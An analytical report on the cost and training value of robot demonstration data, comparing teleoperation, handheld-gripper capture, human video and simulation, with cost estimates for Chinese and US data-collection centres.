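# The cost of a useful hour of robot training data: teleoperation, handheld capture, human video and simulation compared

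## How robot training data is recorded, and how to price a useful hour

Robot training data consists of recordings of physical tasks, such as folding a shirt or placing a cup on a shelf, in a form that a machine-learning model can learn from. Developers of language models could start from a huge stock of existing text. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that robotics has no comparable public stock, so the recordings have to be made and paid for. Methods differ widely in what an hour costs and in how much a robot learns from it, and a robot often learns less from a cheap hour. A fair comparison therefore needs a unit that covers both cost and learning.

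Most of these recordings are used for imitation learning. At each moment of a recording, the model receives the camera images and the robot's state (the positions of its joints and gripper) and predicts the next action. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between its predictions and the demonstrator's actions, averaged over every recorded moment. The trained model, which maps images and state to actions, is called a policy. Many policies predict a stretch of movement at once. The policy for delicate hand work in *TacOT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) predicts 64 steps at 30 steps a second, about two seconds of motion, then carries out the first eight and predicts again.

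This procedure needs a record of what the robot would have observed and what it should have done. Any camera can record the observations. The movements, recorded as action labels, are harder to get, and the main recording methods differ most in how they get them.

### Four ways to record a task

In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot through the task while the robot logs its own movements and cameras film the scene. The robot's sensors measure the action labels directly, and the robot can make every movement recorded. The drawbacks, according to Potter, are that each operator occupies a robot, the controls are clumsy, and operators often cannot feel the object they are handling. Some set-ups also need a second person. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) counted two people for every teleoperation session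 and one for every filming session.

Handheld capture uses a robot's gripper without the rest of the robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger-operated gripper that carries one wide-angle camera. Software combines the video with data from the camera's motion sensors to recover the gripper's path through space, and markers on the fingers show how far it is open. The path and opening form the action label, so handheld capture also gives measured labels, but they describe only the gripper, not the arm that will hold it. Chi and colleagues therefore check each path against the geometry of a particular robot and drop those its arm cannot follow.

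First-person video needs only a camera worn by someone at work. The footage contains no robot actions, so software has to estimate the hand's position and finger angles from the images and translate them into robot movements, which is called retargeting. Whether the footage helps at all can depend on how well the software does this. In *Hand2Robot*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand on 20 robot demonstrations per task plus 100 videos of people doing the same tasks, filmed with a fixed side camera rather than a worn one. With the robot demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 48.3% of trials. Adding the videos raised this to 80.0% with their own labelling method, but lowered it to 18.3% with a standard hand tracker and basic retargeting. Li and colleagues instead measured the human hand with sensor gloves that had force sensors on the fingertips, but this solves only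 part of the problem because the movements still have to be translated to a robot hand.

Simulation replaces most of the recording with computation. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), a person spends about a minute filming one performance of a task and scanning the objects. Software then builds 3D models of the objects, creates variants of them, plans the robot's motion and generates 2,000 demonstrations in about two hours on one graphics processor. The action labels are exact because the software planned the motion, but the simulated images and contacts may not resemble real ones closely enough for the skill to work on a real robot.

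### Pretraining, post-training and the embodiment gap

Large robot models are usually pretrained on large, varied data, then fitted to one robot and its tasks in a smaller post-training stage. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanScale* that pretraining benefits from coverage (many scenes, objects and behaviours), while post-training benefits from alignment (images and actions that match the target robot). An hour of kitchen footage from a stranger's head camera may therefore be worth a good deal in pretraining and very little in post-training, so a buyer needs to know which stage the hour is for before judging its price.

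Alignment matters because of the embodiment gap, the differences in body, sensors and movement between whoever made the data and the robot that must use it. The training images show skin and fingers, while the robot's camera shows metal. The movements also differ, because human and robot hands have different joints and proportions. Lee and colleagues add that even a perfect translation of the hand's shape would leave out how firmly the robot must grip. Teleoperation data has this gap too, unless it was recorded on the target robot.

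### What sellers and buyers mean by valid data

Suppliers quote hours of "valid" data, and the word has at least three meanings. TMTPost's *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* ("Who is earning the robots' tuition fees?"), a September 2026 article on China's robot-data industry, separates them:

- The recording is complete. The demonstrator finished the task, nothing blocked the camera, the sensors stayed on, and images and commands line up in time.
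- The recording fits the buyer's training set, after cleaning, labelling and alignment.
- The recording improves the robot, which succeeds more often, copes with more situations or recovers better from mistakes after training on it.

A supplier who delivers 1,000 valid hours may have met only the standards of completeness and fit, while the customer expected a more capable robot. Fit also varies with the customer. Arms have six or seven joints, hands have two or five fingers, and cameras sit in different places, so a trajectory that one company can train on directly may need conversion at another or be unusable there.

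Data can pass both of those checks and still make a model worse. TMTPost describes a test by the robotics company XDOF, which taught a robot to fold T-shirts and saw it succeed 20 times out of 20. The team then added more demonstrations, all of which ended with a folded shirt. Success fell to 2 out of 20, and later to zero. The added recordings contained pauses, hesitations and repeated grasps, and the model learned those too. One company's test is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism follows from imitation learning, which trains a model to match the demonstrator's actions, including any hesitation.

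### The cost of a useful hour

Comparing quoted prices requires three quantities. The cost per recorded hour, c, covers all spending on an hour of raw recording, including pay for the demonstrator and any helper, equipment, and the computing that estimates labels. The yield, y, is the share of recorded hours that are accepted because they pass the checks for completeness and fit. The transfer rate, k, is the number of hours of teleoperation on the target robot that one accepted hour replaces. It measures the remaining sense of validity, which is how much the data improves the robot.

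Dividing c by y gives the cost of an accepted hour. Dividing again by k gives the cost of a useful hour, the amount of data that improves the robot as much as one accepted hour of teleoperation on that robot:

cost per useful hour = c / (y × k)

For teleoperation on the target robot, k is 1 by definition, so the cost per useful hour is c / y. The table below shows a worked example in which every number is invented.

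| Invented example | Teleoperation | First-person video |
|---|---:|---:|
| c, cost per recorded hour | $100 | $10 |
| y, yield | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c / y, cost per accepted hour | $200 | $25 |
| k, transfer rate | 1 | 0.25 |
| c / (y × k), cost per useful hour | $200 | $100 |

The price of a recorded hour differs tenfold, but the price of a useful hour differs only twofold. The video is cheaper per useful hour only if k is above 0.125, the ratio of the two accepted-hour costs.

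Estimates of yield, y, need as much caution as estimates of k. One supplier told TMTPost that at least one in three or four of its recordings was valid, which TMTPost called relatively efficient for the industry. At a yield of 0.25, an accepted hour costs four times as much as a recorded one. Some prices already refer to accepted hours, so dividing them by y would count the waste twice.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the robot data that human recordings usually need beside them, which the buyer pays for at the teleoperation price. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the video works only alongside 20 accepted hours of teleoperation, and that the buyer wants the equivalent of 100 such hours. The teleoperation costs $4,000 and the remaining 80 useful hours cost $8,000 as video, for a total of $12,000, compared with $20,000 for teleoperation alone. That saves 40%, but a buyer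 who wants the equivalent of only 25 hours saves just 10%, paying $4,500 instead of $5,000.

Some real values of c are in dollars and others are in yuan. This report converts all yuan prices at 6.7052 to the dollar, the official central rate for 3 December 2026 in Xinhua's *Chinese yuan strengthens to 6.7052 against USD Thursday* (2026), so 1,000 yuan is about $149. The yuan has risen during 2026, to its highest level in nearly four and a half years according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Yuan Strengthens Against US Dollar to Hit 4.5-Year High*, so prices from earlier in the year look slightly higher in dollars than when buyers paid them.

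### Why the transfer rate is not a constant

The idea behind k comes from research on language models. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) defines "effective data transferred" as the extra data a model without pretraining would need to match a pretrained one. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the same accounting to robot demonstrations. The researchers trained policies on different numbers of demonstrations from experienced and inexperienced teleoperators, and measured how many from each group a policy needed to reach the same success rate. The ratio is an exchange rate between the groups. Both groups steered simulated robots with the same equipment, so the embodiment gap did not affect the result, but the exchange rate still changed with almost everything the researchers varied.

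The relative value of an inexperienced demonstrator's data depended on the time limit and the task. For fitting a square nut onto a rod within 25 seconds, the inexperienced group's data had to be 1.55 times as large to match the experienced group's, so each demonstration was worth about 0.65 of an experienced one. With a limit of 100 seconds, the multiple fell to 1.11 and the value rose to 0.90. Policies trained on slow demonstrations are slow themselves, so their late successes count as failures under a short limit. For moving a can between bins, the multiple was 1.88 at 25 seconds and 1.61 at 100.

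The results for mixed datasets also could not be predicted from the values Guo and colleagues found for each group separately. A half-and-half set for the nut task needed 13% more demonstrations than the separate values imply. With 100 demonstrations and the long time limit, the mixed set even did worse than the inexperienced group's data alone, 47% against 52%. The price a buyer should pay for inexperienced operators' work therefore depends on what the dataset already contains. Under the short limit, replacing experienced operators with inexperienced ones saves money only if the inexperienced operators earn less than about a third of the experienced hourly wage. Adding their recordings to 40 existing experienced demonstrations is worthwhile only if they earn less than about 0.24 of that wage.

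Economists have a name for a quantity like this, the marginal rate of substitution:

k = (gain from one more accepted hour of the other data) / (gain from one more accepted hour of teleoperation)

Both gains change as the dataset grows, so k applies only to a given amount of robot data and of the other kind. This dependence is strongest for human data. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, adding 100 human videos to 20 robot demonstrations helped nearly as much as adding 40 more robot demonstrations, an average rate of about 0.4 robot demonstrations per video. With no robot demonstrations, the same 100 videos gave 8.3% success. *DexRoam* (2026), which trains mobile two-armed robots, reports no success from human data alone and a sharp rise when ten robot demonstrations are added. Li and colleagues found that extra human demonstrations helped less as robot demonstrations became plentiful.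 The rate seems to be low with no robot data, higher with a little, and lower again with a lot, although none of these experiments covers the whole range.

Lee and colleagues' method also required someone to pay for robot data, even though their robot learned tasks from human video without any teleoperated demonstrations in the policy's training set. The method first converts each video into a synthetic video of the robot, and the models that do this were trained on robot recordings, including teleoperated demonstrations of four of the tasks.

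Sometimes k has no finite value. Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on human video and another on recordings from a variety of robots, then tested both on unfamiliar tasks. Performance improved consistently with more hours of human video, but not with more hours of robot data anywhere between 100 and 5,000 hours. No amount of that robot data within the tested range would have matched the human video.

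### Hours and episodes

Experiments usually count demonstrations, also called episodes, while sellers usually charge by the hour. The number of demonstrations per hour varies because people work faster with their own hands than through a robot. According to Lee and colleagues, one person-hour of teleoperation gives 14 minutes of footage and 38 demonstrations, while one person-hour of filming gives 45 minutes and 214 demonstrations. Filming therefore produces 3.2 times as much footage but 5.6 times as many demonstrations.

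A transfer rate per demonstration must therefore be multiplied by the number of demonstrations in an hour of the other data, and divided by the number in an hour of teleoperation, before it can enter the formula. At the pace Lee and colleagues measured, an hour of film holds about 285 demonstrations and an hour of teleoperation about 163. If one filmed demonstration were worth half a teleoperated one, k per hour would be 0.88, and filming would deliver 2.8 times as much training value per hour of labour as teleoperation. All three figures (0.5, 0.88 and 2.8) describe the same data and are easy to confuse.

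Adjusting for recording time can also lower the estimated value of data. In the nut task, a demonstration by an inexperienced teleoperator was worth 0.65 of one by an experienced teleoperator but took 1.93 times as long, so an hour of inexperienced recordings was worth only a third of an experienced hour.

One study's correction also can't be applied to another. Ma and colleagues count roughly 45,000 trajectories in 100 hours of human video and 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data, a ratio of 5.6. The ratio in Lee and colleagues' footage is 1.75. Some of that difference may come from how each team cuts long recordings into pieces. The labour needed for a robot demonstration, relative to a human one, also varies by task. In *EgoHumanoid-V2* (2026), a robot demonstration took 2.92 times as much work as a human one for closing a laptop and 5.45 times as much for pulling a curtain.

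Recording speed alone does not determine how useful an hour of data is either. In *FOMI* (2026), demonstrators recorded 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes without a robot, compared with 8.4 by teleoperation. But with 25 demonstrations per task, training on the robot-free data produced 42.0% success, compared with 70.5% for the teleoperated data.

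## What an hour of teleoperation data costs

Prices for teleoperation data are easiest to find in China, where companies and local governments have built dozens of centres to record it. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts the number of centres at 30 or more at the end of 2025. Interact Analysis, a market-research firm, counted 64 in use at the end of April 2026, and at least 90 including those planned or under construction, according to TMTPost. At least 13 had more than 100 robots. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 2026) reports in *具身智能训练场研究报告* ("Research report on embodied-AI training sites") that more than 70 were in use by the end of June and another 46 were on the way. The number seems to have roughly doubled in half a year, though the three counts may define a centre differently.

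### Inside a data-collection centre

A typical centre contains full-size copies of kitchens, shops and factory lines. Operators stand beside the robots and steer them with virtual-reality headsets and hand controllers, or by moving a second pair of arms whose motion the robot follows. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, started building large centres like this in 2024. According to CAICT, AgiBot's Shanghai factory covers more than 200 tasks and over 3,000 kinds of object, at three levels of difficulty, and the company shares its recording methods with partner sites around the country and collects their data. AgiBot has published part of its own data as AgiBot World. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts that dataset at about 3,000 hours of two-armed work across roughly 200 tasks.

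The number of people needed per robot varies. One operator can usually steer only one robot, and an industry insider told TMTPost that a robot often needs two people working together. At the Shijingshan centre in Beijing, which The Standard calls China's largest for humanoid robots, each robot has one dedicated trainer.

TMTPost estimates from public information that an experienced operator working eight hours produces only two to three hours of valid data on average, or 25% to 38% of paid hours.

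Workers' accounts help explain where the rest of the shift goes. A 26-year-old operator in Beijing, interviewed for 钛媒体's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026) ("For 120 yuan a day, I am a robot's teacher"), works from 9:30 to 6:30 and rests for 15 minutes after every 45 minutes of operating the robot. If lunch takes an hour, that leaves about six hours at the controls, during which a loose cable or bad network connection can stop the recording. Easy tasks such as folding a towel take under two minutes, and the operator can sometimes record 200 in an afternoon, but a hard task such as working a soft pillow into its case can take a week.

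More time is lost when recordings fail quality checks. Robotics Center, a US company that sells data-collection services, tells customers to expect 20% to 40% of demonstrations of a new task to fail. At that rate, 2.5 accepted hours would require roughly three to four recorded hours. The other two or three hours at the controls would go on scene resets, faults and abandoned attempts. This estimate is rough because it combines one Chinese worker's timetable with an American company's rejection rate.

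### Wages, production costs and sale prices

Three different amounts of money circulate as the cost of an hour of data, and they differ by a factor of ten or more.

- The wage is what the operator earns for an hour at work. TMTPost found data-collection jobs at 8,000 to 15,000 yuan a month ($1,190 to $2,240), though these were posts that required a technical background or work at a client's site. With 22 eight-hour shifts a month, 8,000 yuan comes to 45 yuan ($7) an hour.
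- The production cost is what the centre spends on an accepted hour. CAICT cites a figure from the business-data company IT Juzi of about 275 yuan ($41) for large operations, including equipment depreciation, labour and the site. Small operations can spend several thousand yuan.
- The sale price is what a customer pays. TMTPost gives 500 to 1,000 yuan ($75 to $149) an hour. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("At 10 yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots"), found the same range in November, against 100 to 300 yuan for recordings made without a robot.

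A seller keeps only part of the gap between production cost and sale price. 易 points out that the hours recorded, the hours that pass the collector's own checks and the hours the customer accepts are often three different totals. A customer can return a batch after the seller has paid for labour, equipment and processing. If the customer returns a fifth of the hours, each hour sold costs the seller 25% more.

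### The cost of one station

The table below estimates the cost of running one robot station for one shift, at a site with 100 robots that runs one shift a day, 264 days a year. It uses reported figures where they exist and assumptions elsewhere. The operator's pay is at the bottom of the range TMTPost reports, and the helper earns about what 钛媒体 reports for a full-time worker in Chongqing who films housework. The robot costs about as much as AgiBot's G1, which Allshire and colleagues price at $30,000. The three-year life and the repair rate are based on Robotics Center's figures. The site figures are assumptions within the broad ranges that CAICT gives for fitting out and running a centre.

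| Part of the cost | Basis | Yuan per shift |
|---|---|---:|
| Operator | 8,000 yuan a month | 364 |
| Second person | 5,000 yuan a month | 227 |
| Robot, controls and repairs | 200,000 yuan over three years, plus 7.5% a year for repairs | 309 |
| Site | 10 million yuan over three years and 3 million a year to run, shared by 100 stations | 240 |
| Checking | one checker on 8,000 yuan a month for every five stations | 73 |
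| Total | | 1,213 |

Resets have no separate line because they happen during working hours, which wages already cover. Labour makes up 55% of the total, the robot about a quarter and the site a fifth. A second daily shift would spread the cost of buying the robot and fitting out the site over twice as many hours, but the centre would have to pay a second set of wages, so the cost per shift would fall by only about 16%.

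The centre spends nearly the same on a shift whether it yields two accepted hours or four, so the cost of an accepted hour depends heavily on yield. The second row of the next table shows a station with lower labour costs, where one operator earns 5,000 yuan a month and has no helper.

| Cost per accepted hour | 2 hours a shift | 3 hours a shift | 4 hours a shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two people (1,213 yuan a shift) | 606 yuan ($90) | 404 yuan ($60) | 303 yuan ($45) |
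| One cheaper operator (849 yuan a shift) | 425 yuan ($63) | 283 yuan ($42) | 212 yuan ($32) |

Raising the yield from two accepted hours to four saves the two-person station 303 yuan per accepted hour. A free robot with free repairs would save only 155 yuan per accepted hour at the two-hour yield. A centre therefore gains more from fewer faults, faster resets and better-trained operators than from any plausible discount on robots.

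To reach IT Juzi's 275 yuan, the two-person station would need 4.4 accepted hours a shift, well above what TMTPost reports. The leaner station gets close at three hours. So 275 yuan is believable for a well-run centre with one modestly paid operator per robot, but probably too low for one that needs two people per robot.

### Whether selling the data pays for a centre

At 500 yuan, the lowest reported sale price, the two-person station breaks even at about 2.4 accepted hours a shift, which is in the middle of the usual range. It makes money at higher prices if the data sells.

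CAICT doubts that sales alone can readily repay the investment. In its example, a centre costs 50 million yuan ($7.5 million) to build and produces 100,000 hours a year. Even if it sells every hour, it needs more than three years to recover the investment. That implies a surplus of less than 167 yuan an hour, a thin margin at prices of 500 yuan and up. CAICT does not give the running costs behind the example. Its finding is still more credible than a typical industry forecast, because one of the report's lead authors operates a training site and AgiBot contributed to the report. Neither has an obvious reason to make the business look worse than it is.

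Unsold hours are the larger risk. The 100-robot site in the estimate costs about 30 million yuan to equip and another 22 million a year to staff and run. At 2.5 accepted hours a shift, it produces 66,000 hours a year. If it sells them all at 500 yuan each, it recovers its investment in 2.7 years. At that price, it has to sell two-thirds of them just to cover its running costs.

Demand at that level is far from certain. One industry insider told TMTPost that buyers often choose cheaper simulated data first and pay for real-robot data only when a task is nearly ready to deliver to a customer. Some local governments that fund centres ask robot companies to promise to buy back the data, which suggests that these governments also see a risk of weak demand. The companies that equip the centres are paid whether or not the data sells. The robot maker UBTech won two contracts, in Huizhou and Hohhot,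 worth more than 130 million yuan ($19 million) in total.

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center has more than 150 robots and has delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside clients, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). At 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, that data would be worth 15 to 30 million yuan. At 2.5 accepted hours a shift, 150 robots working one shift a day would produce that much in less than four months, although the centre also records data for its own robots, and some of the delivered hours may come from equipment that records without a robot. The centre wants to build a dataset of a million hours, which would take its present robots about ten years at the same rate.

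CAICT expects the centres already in use across the country to produce data on the scale of ten million hours in 2026. Seventy sites with 100 robots each would produce only about 4.6 million accepted hours a year if each robot produced 2.5 accepted hours a shift. The forecast probably includes recordings made without robots, extra shifts or unchecked hours. CAICT itself warns that a centre's recording capacity differs from the amount of data usable for training.

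### Pay and equipment in the United States

American operators do much the same work for several times the pay. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes one who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours the same cup of coffee. Robotics Center estimates 2025 wages at $20 to $35 an hour in mid-cost cities and $30 to $50 in San Francisco or New York. It adds 30% to 40% for benefits, payroll tax and equipment, so an operator paid $28 an hour costs the employer up to about $40. These estimates come from a single company, which has a reason to make in-house recording look expensive because it sells the alternative.

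Suppose an American station uses the same $30,000 robot and one operator who costs $38 an hour. Each shift costs $304 for labour, $46 for the robot and repairs, and about $30 for checking, or $380 in total before rent. If the shift yields two to three accepted hours, each costs $127 to $190. Without its site and helper costs, the Chinese station spends $37 to $56 per accepted hour. If yields are equal, an accepted hour costs about 3.4 times as much at the American station.

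Cheap robots make less difference where wages are high. Allshire and colleagues recorded 3,553 hours on two-armed stations that cost $8,000 each, compared with about $20,000 for ALOHA, a two-armed system popular in research labs. Replacing the $30,000 robot with an $8,000 one would cut the cost of an hour of data by 9% in the United States and 30% in China.

Small projects pay far more than either estimate suggests. Robotics Center puts the full cost of one demonstration at $6 to $11 for simple picking and placing, and at $54 to $157 for tasks that need two arms or involve soft materials. The average recording in Allshire and colleagues' dataset lasts 95 seconds. At that length, an hour of two-armed data would contain about 38 demonstrations and cost roughly $2,000 to $6,000. The difference comes mostly from pace. The company assumes an operator completes only 5 to 15 such demonstrations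 a day, or 8 to 24 minutes of recording, compared with two to three hours at a Chinese centre. Its figures are rough, since elsewhere on the same page it estimates 15 to 30 a day for two-armed tasks. But they are consistent with CAICT's point that an hour costs many times more at small scale, where a team spends much of its time setting up, calibrating cameras and redesigning the task.

### DROID, a year's work by 50 people

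Before the centres, universities recorded most of the shared data. The best-known result is DROID, a dataset built by 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe. According to CAICT, 50 people using the same model of robot arm recorded 76,000 demonstrations in 12 months, about 350 hours in total, or an average of seven hours per person.

At 2.5 accepted hours a shift, one station in a Chinese centre would need 140 shifts to record 350 accepted hours. A centre with 100 stations would need less than two days. At current Chinese prices, those 350 hours would sell for 175,000 to 350,000 yuan ($26,000 to $52,000).

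The hours aren't equivalent, though. The DROID teams carried their robot arms to more than 500 scenes, as Allshire and colleagues note, and moving and setting up a robot takes time. A centre saves that time by keeping its robots in one place, but its data is less varied as a result. CAICT finds that many sites record the same few tasks, such as folding clothes and tidying tables, with few kinds of table and few arrangements of objects. However, most DROID tasks involve only picking up one object and placing it, while newer datasets include longer and more delicate work.

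### Accepted hours that do harm

A centre usually checks that the robot completed the task and that the files are intact. Those checks would not have caught the hesitant demonstrations that XDOF added to its shirt-folding robot's training data. The robot's successes fell from 20 in 20 trials to 2, a drop much too large to be due to chance. But TMTPost doesn't say how many demonstrations XDOF added, so the test doesn't show how much hesitant data a training set can contain before performance suffers.

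The Beijing operator quoted by 钛媒体 saw a milder case. The operator sometimes closed the robot's gripper on nothing, out of habit, and the trained robot's gripper later twitched in the same way. The company requires each recording to begin with the hands level in front of the body, but some colleagues held theirs higher, and the robot learned to start too high. The towel still gets folded despite these errors, so checking only the result will not catch them.

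Differences in how operators do a task can also make the data less useful, because one model has trouble fitting all their demonstrations. Allshire and colleagues, some of whom work at XDOF, had this problem when they taught a robot to fold cardboard boxes. Their pretrained model could not do the task, so they recorded ten new hours under stricter instructions to make the demonstrations more consistent. After training on those hours, the model still succeeded only 24% of the time. They expected more data of the same kind to help, but judged it too expensive to collect for every difficult task.

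Sometimes the action labels are at fault. Researchers at Alibaba tested whether the commands in public robot datasets matched how the robot then moved. CAICT reports that in one part of the RoboMIND dataset, recorded with Universal Robots arms, 81% of the data failed the test. Teleoperation can measure actions exactly, but that advantage is lost if the recording is badly synchronised or converted.

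Stricter checks can remove some of these faults, but they lower the yield. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, rejected failed demonstrations, those that began from a badly reset scene, and those in which the operator hesitated too much. If the two-person station yielded 2.5 accepted hours a shift and a similar rule removed half of them, the cost of each remaining hour would double from 485 to 970 yuan, close to the top of the market price range. A buyer who pays 500 yuan an hour is therefore probably not getting data selected this strictly, unless the operators are very good.

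It is unclear how far to take this selection. The *RoboDojo* team had four operators record each task so that the model would not learn one person's habits, while Allshire and colleagues tightened their instructions to make operators more alike. Both choices make sense if variety helps when it comes from the situations the robot meets and hurts when it comes from pauses and arbitrary differences in style. According to CAICT, some centres now also keep failed attempts and the recoveries that follow them, because a robot has to learn what to do after a mistake.

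The damage from uneven demonstrations may also be limited to small training sets for one task. Allshire and colleagues compared models with no pretraining, 3,500 hours and 7,000 hours on four delicate tasks, including taking a credit card out of a wallet. More pretraining gave better results on every task. This shows that a large collection from many operators can be valuable even though its demonstrations are uneven, but it doesn't isolate the effect of extra hours, because the two pretraining sets also differed in content.

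### What the higher price buys

Developers still use teleoperation despite its cost because, as Potter notes, the data closely matches what the robot can do. The action labels are exact, and with suitable sensors the recording also includes the forces the robot applied. These qualities matter most in post-training, where companies such as NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence use real-robot data.

A robot can learn a single task from a modest amount of data. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) used about 131 hours of demonstrations, recorded on eight two-armed stations, to train a robot that folded 90% of the T-shirts it was given. At Chinese sale prices, those hours would cost 65,500 to 131,000 yuan ($9,800 to $19,500). The project also used more than 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost at least $10,000 to $15,000 at the $2 to $3 an hour that Robotics Center quotes. Although teleoperation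 is expensive by the hour, the data for a single skill may cost no more than the computing.

Teleoperation also lets a person correct the robot's mistakes, and these corrections can be more useful than complete demonstrations. Allshire and colleagues' robot succeeded only 24% of the time after training on their ten hours of box-folding data. They noticed that it had learned the overall task but could not make the small adjustments it needed. They let it work by itself, took over the controls when it got stuck, and trained it on the recordings. Each round took 1 to 1.5 hours of recording, with a person steering for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second. The researchers credit these corrections with making the robot good at the task. At Chinese prices, a round would cost no more than about 1,500 yuan ($224).

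## Recording with handheld grippers instead of a robot

Handheld capture needs no robot, fitted-out site or second person. Together, these make up almost two-thirds of the cost of a teleoperation shift in the estimate for a Chinese centre. A collector can work in an ordinary kitchen or shop. The method spread after Chi and colleagues released the designs and software for the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) in 2024.

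### How UMI turns hand movements into robot actions

The UMI gripper has two parallel jaws with soft fingers. The robot uses the same fingers, with the same camera in the same position behind them. The camera therefore records almost the same picture whether a person or a robot holds the gripper, which removes most of the embodiment gap in the images.

A camera on the wrist captures little of the scene, and the object in the gripper hides part of the view. Chi and colleagues fitted a fisheye lens that covers 155 degrees, and mirrors that show the object from the side at the edges of the picture. In one task, the robot had to put an espresso cup on a saucer with the handle pointing the right way. It succeeded in all 20 trials with the full fisheye view, but in only 11 with the images cropped to the view of an ordinary camera.

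To track the gripper, the collector first films each new location for about a minute. Software builds a map of visual landmarks from this video, then works out where the camera was in every frame of the later recordings. When frames are too blurred to match to the map, the software uses the camera's motion sensors to estimate its position.

For training, the software expresses the next stretch of movement relative to the gripper's current position, such as ten centimetres forward and five down. The robot can copy this without knowing where the person stood. When Chi and colleagues used positions relative to the robot's base instead, success on the cup task fell to 5 in 20, probably because the two coordinate systems did not line up exactly.

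A robot also has delays that a handheld recording lacks, because its images take time to arrive and its motors take time to respond. Chi and colleagues measured these delays and sent commands early to make up for them. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

The last step is to drop paths that are out of the robot's reach or too fast for it. Only this check depends on the arm, so one set of recordings can serve several robots. Chi and colleagues ran the cup policy on a second model of arm, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Both failures happened because a joint reached its limit.

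### Recording speed in 2024 and now

Chi and colleagues had the same person record for 15 minutes with each method, counting resets and robot faults in the time. On the cup task, the handheld gripper produced more than three times as many demonstrations as teleoperation and about half as many as bare hands. On the tossing task, teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations. In a larger collection, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 12 person-hours, or about 117 per person-hour.

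The threefold advantage is now mainly of historical interest, because it was measured against teleoperation with a space mouse, a desktop knob that is slow to use. *XRZero-G0* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer handheld system with teleoperation through a second pair of arms, a method many centres now use. A simple task took 15 seconds with the handheld system and 35 by teleoperation, and a hard one took 70 and 120, so handheld recording was 1.7 to 2.3 times as fast.

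The variety of places where people can record with handheld grippers may matter more than how fast they can record. The 1,400 cup demonstrations came from 30 locations across homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places. A policy trained on them succeeded in 43 of 60 trials at two locations that were not in the data, while one trained only on laboratory recordings failed every time. A teleoperation team would have had to take a robot to all 30 locations to record the same data.

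### Weak points and newer devices

UMI's estimates were off by an average of 6.1 mm for the gripper's position and 10.1 mm for the position of two grippers relative to each other. Tracking can also fail in front of a blank wall, which has no landmarks. *FastUMI* replaces the tracking software with an off-the-shelf tracker, which simplifies the system but does not seem to make tracking more accurate. Wang and colleagues attach each gripper to a virtual-reality controller, which a headset tracks to within about 4 mm.

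*HiFi-UMI* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts the tracking cameras on the collector's head, where they film a patterned cube on each hand. Software calculates the paths after the recording ends, so it can use later frames to correct earlier ones. The average error is 3 mm. The cameras also capture both hands at once, which gives the hands' relative position directly. The accuracy figures for these devices come from different tests, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one device is more accurate.

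Tracking errors matter most for fine work, because they are recorded in the action labels. A robot can correct some of them by using its camera feed as it moves. The best robot in Wei and colleagues' tests put a remote control into a storage box in 85% of trials. That task tolerates more error than inserting a plug into an electrical socket, so the result doesn't show that tracking to within 3 mm is accurate enough for assembly work.

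Force is harder to record than position. UMI captures it only indirectly, through how far the soft fingers bend. Wang and colleagues describe two later devices that measure it. UMI-FT has force sensors in the fingertips and trains the robot to choose how hard to grip, while TacUMI combines touch sensors with a force sensor at the wrist. *RUMI* (2026) adds haptic feedback for the collector and an augmented-reality display. Force and touch sensors make the device more expensive, and a policy that relies on force readings needs similar sensors on the robot.

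A two-jawed gripper also cannot record skills that need several fingers, such as turning a small object within one hand. For these, *DexUMI* (2025) puts an exoskeleton on the collector's hand and uses software to replace the human hand in the video with the robot's. The recordings then suit a particular robot hand, so a buyer is less free to use them on different machines.

Filtering out unreachable movements after recording wastes the collector's work. *FeasibleCap* (2026) guides the collector during recording to keep movements within the robot's limits. The waste may be small for tabletop tasks. When Wei and colleagues replayed their recordings on a simulated two-armed robot, only about 2% failed. More would probably fail on a robot with a shorter reach.

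### What an accepted hour costs

The parts for one UMI gripper cost $73 in 2024, plus $298 for the camera and its accessories. AgileX, an equipment maker, puts the cost of building one at around $800 in its guide *What Is UMI?*. At that price, two grippers cost about a twentieth as much as the $30,000 robot in the teleoperation estimate.

Collectors using handheld grippers are also paid less than teleoperators. The Standard found Chinese companies offering UMI collectors around 20 yuan ($3) an hour, or 200 yuan ($30) a day. That is less than half the lowest reported rate for teleoperators, 45 yuan an hour.

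Developers of the newer devices report high yields. Wang and colleagues accept up to 85% of their recordings. For Wei and colleagues, 98% of recordings pass the tracking step and 98% of those pass the simulated replay, for a yield of about 96%. Their device gives a spoken warning when the picture is too dark, the collector moves too fast or a hand leaves the camera's view, so the collector can fix the problem at once. But these checks mainly test whether a recording is usable, and a clumsy demonstration could still pass. Both teams also measured systems they had built themselves, and an ordinary supplier may get lower yields.

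The table estimates the cost of one collector's eight-hour shift, with the same 264 working days a year as the teleoperation estimate.

| Part of the cost | Basis | Yuan per shift |
|---|---|---:|
| Collector | 200 yuan a day | 200 |
| Two grippers | $800 each, replaced every year | 41 |
| Checking | same as for a teleoperation station | 73 |
| Total | | 314 |

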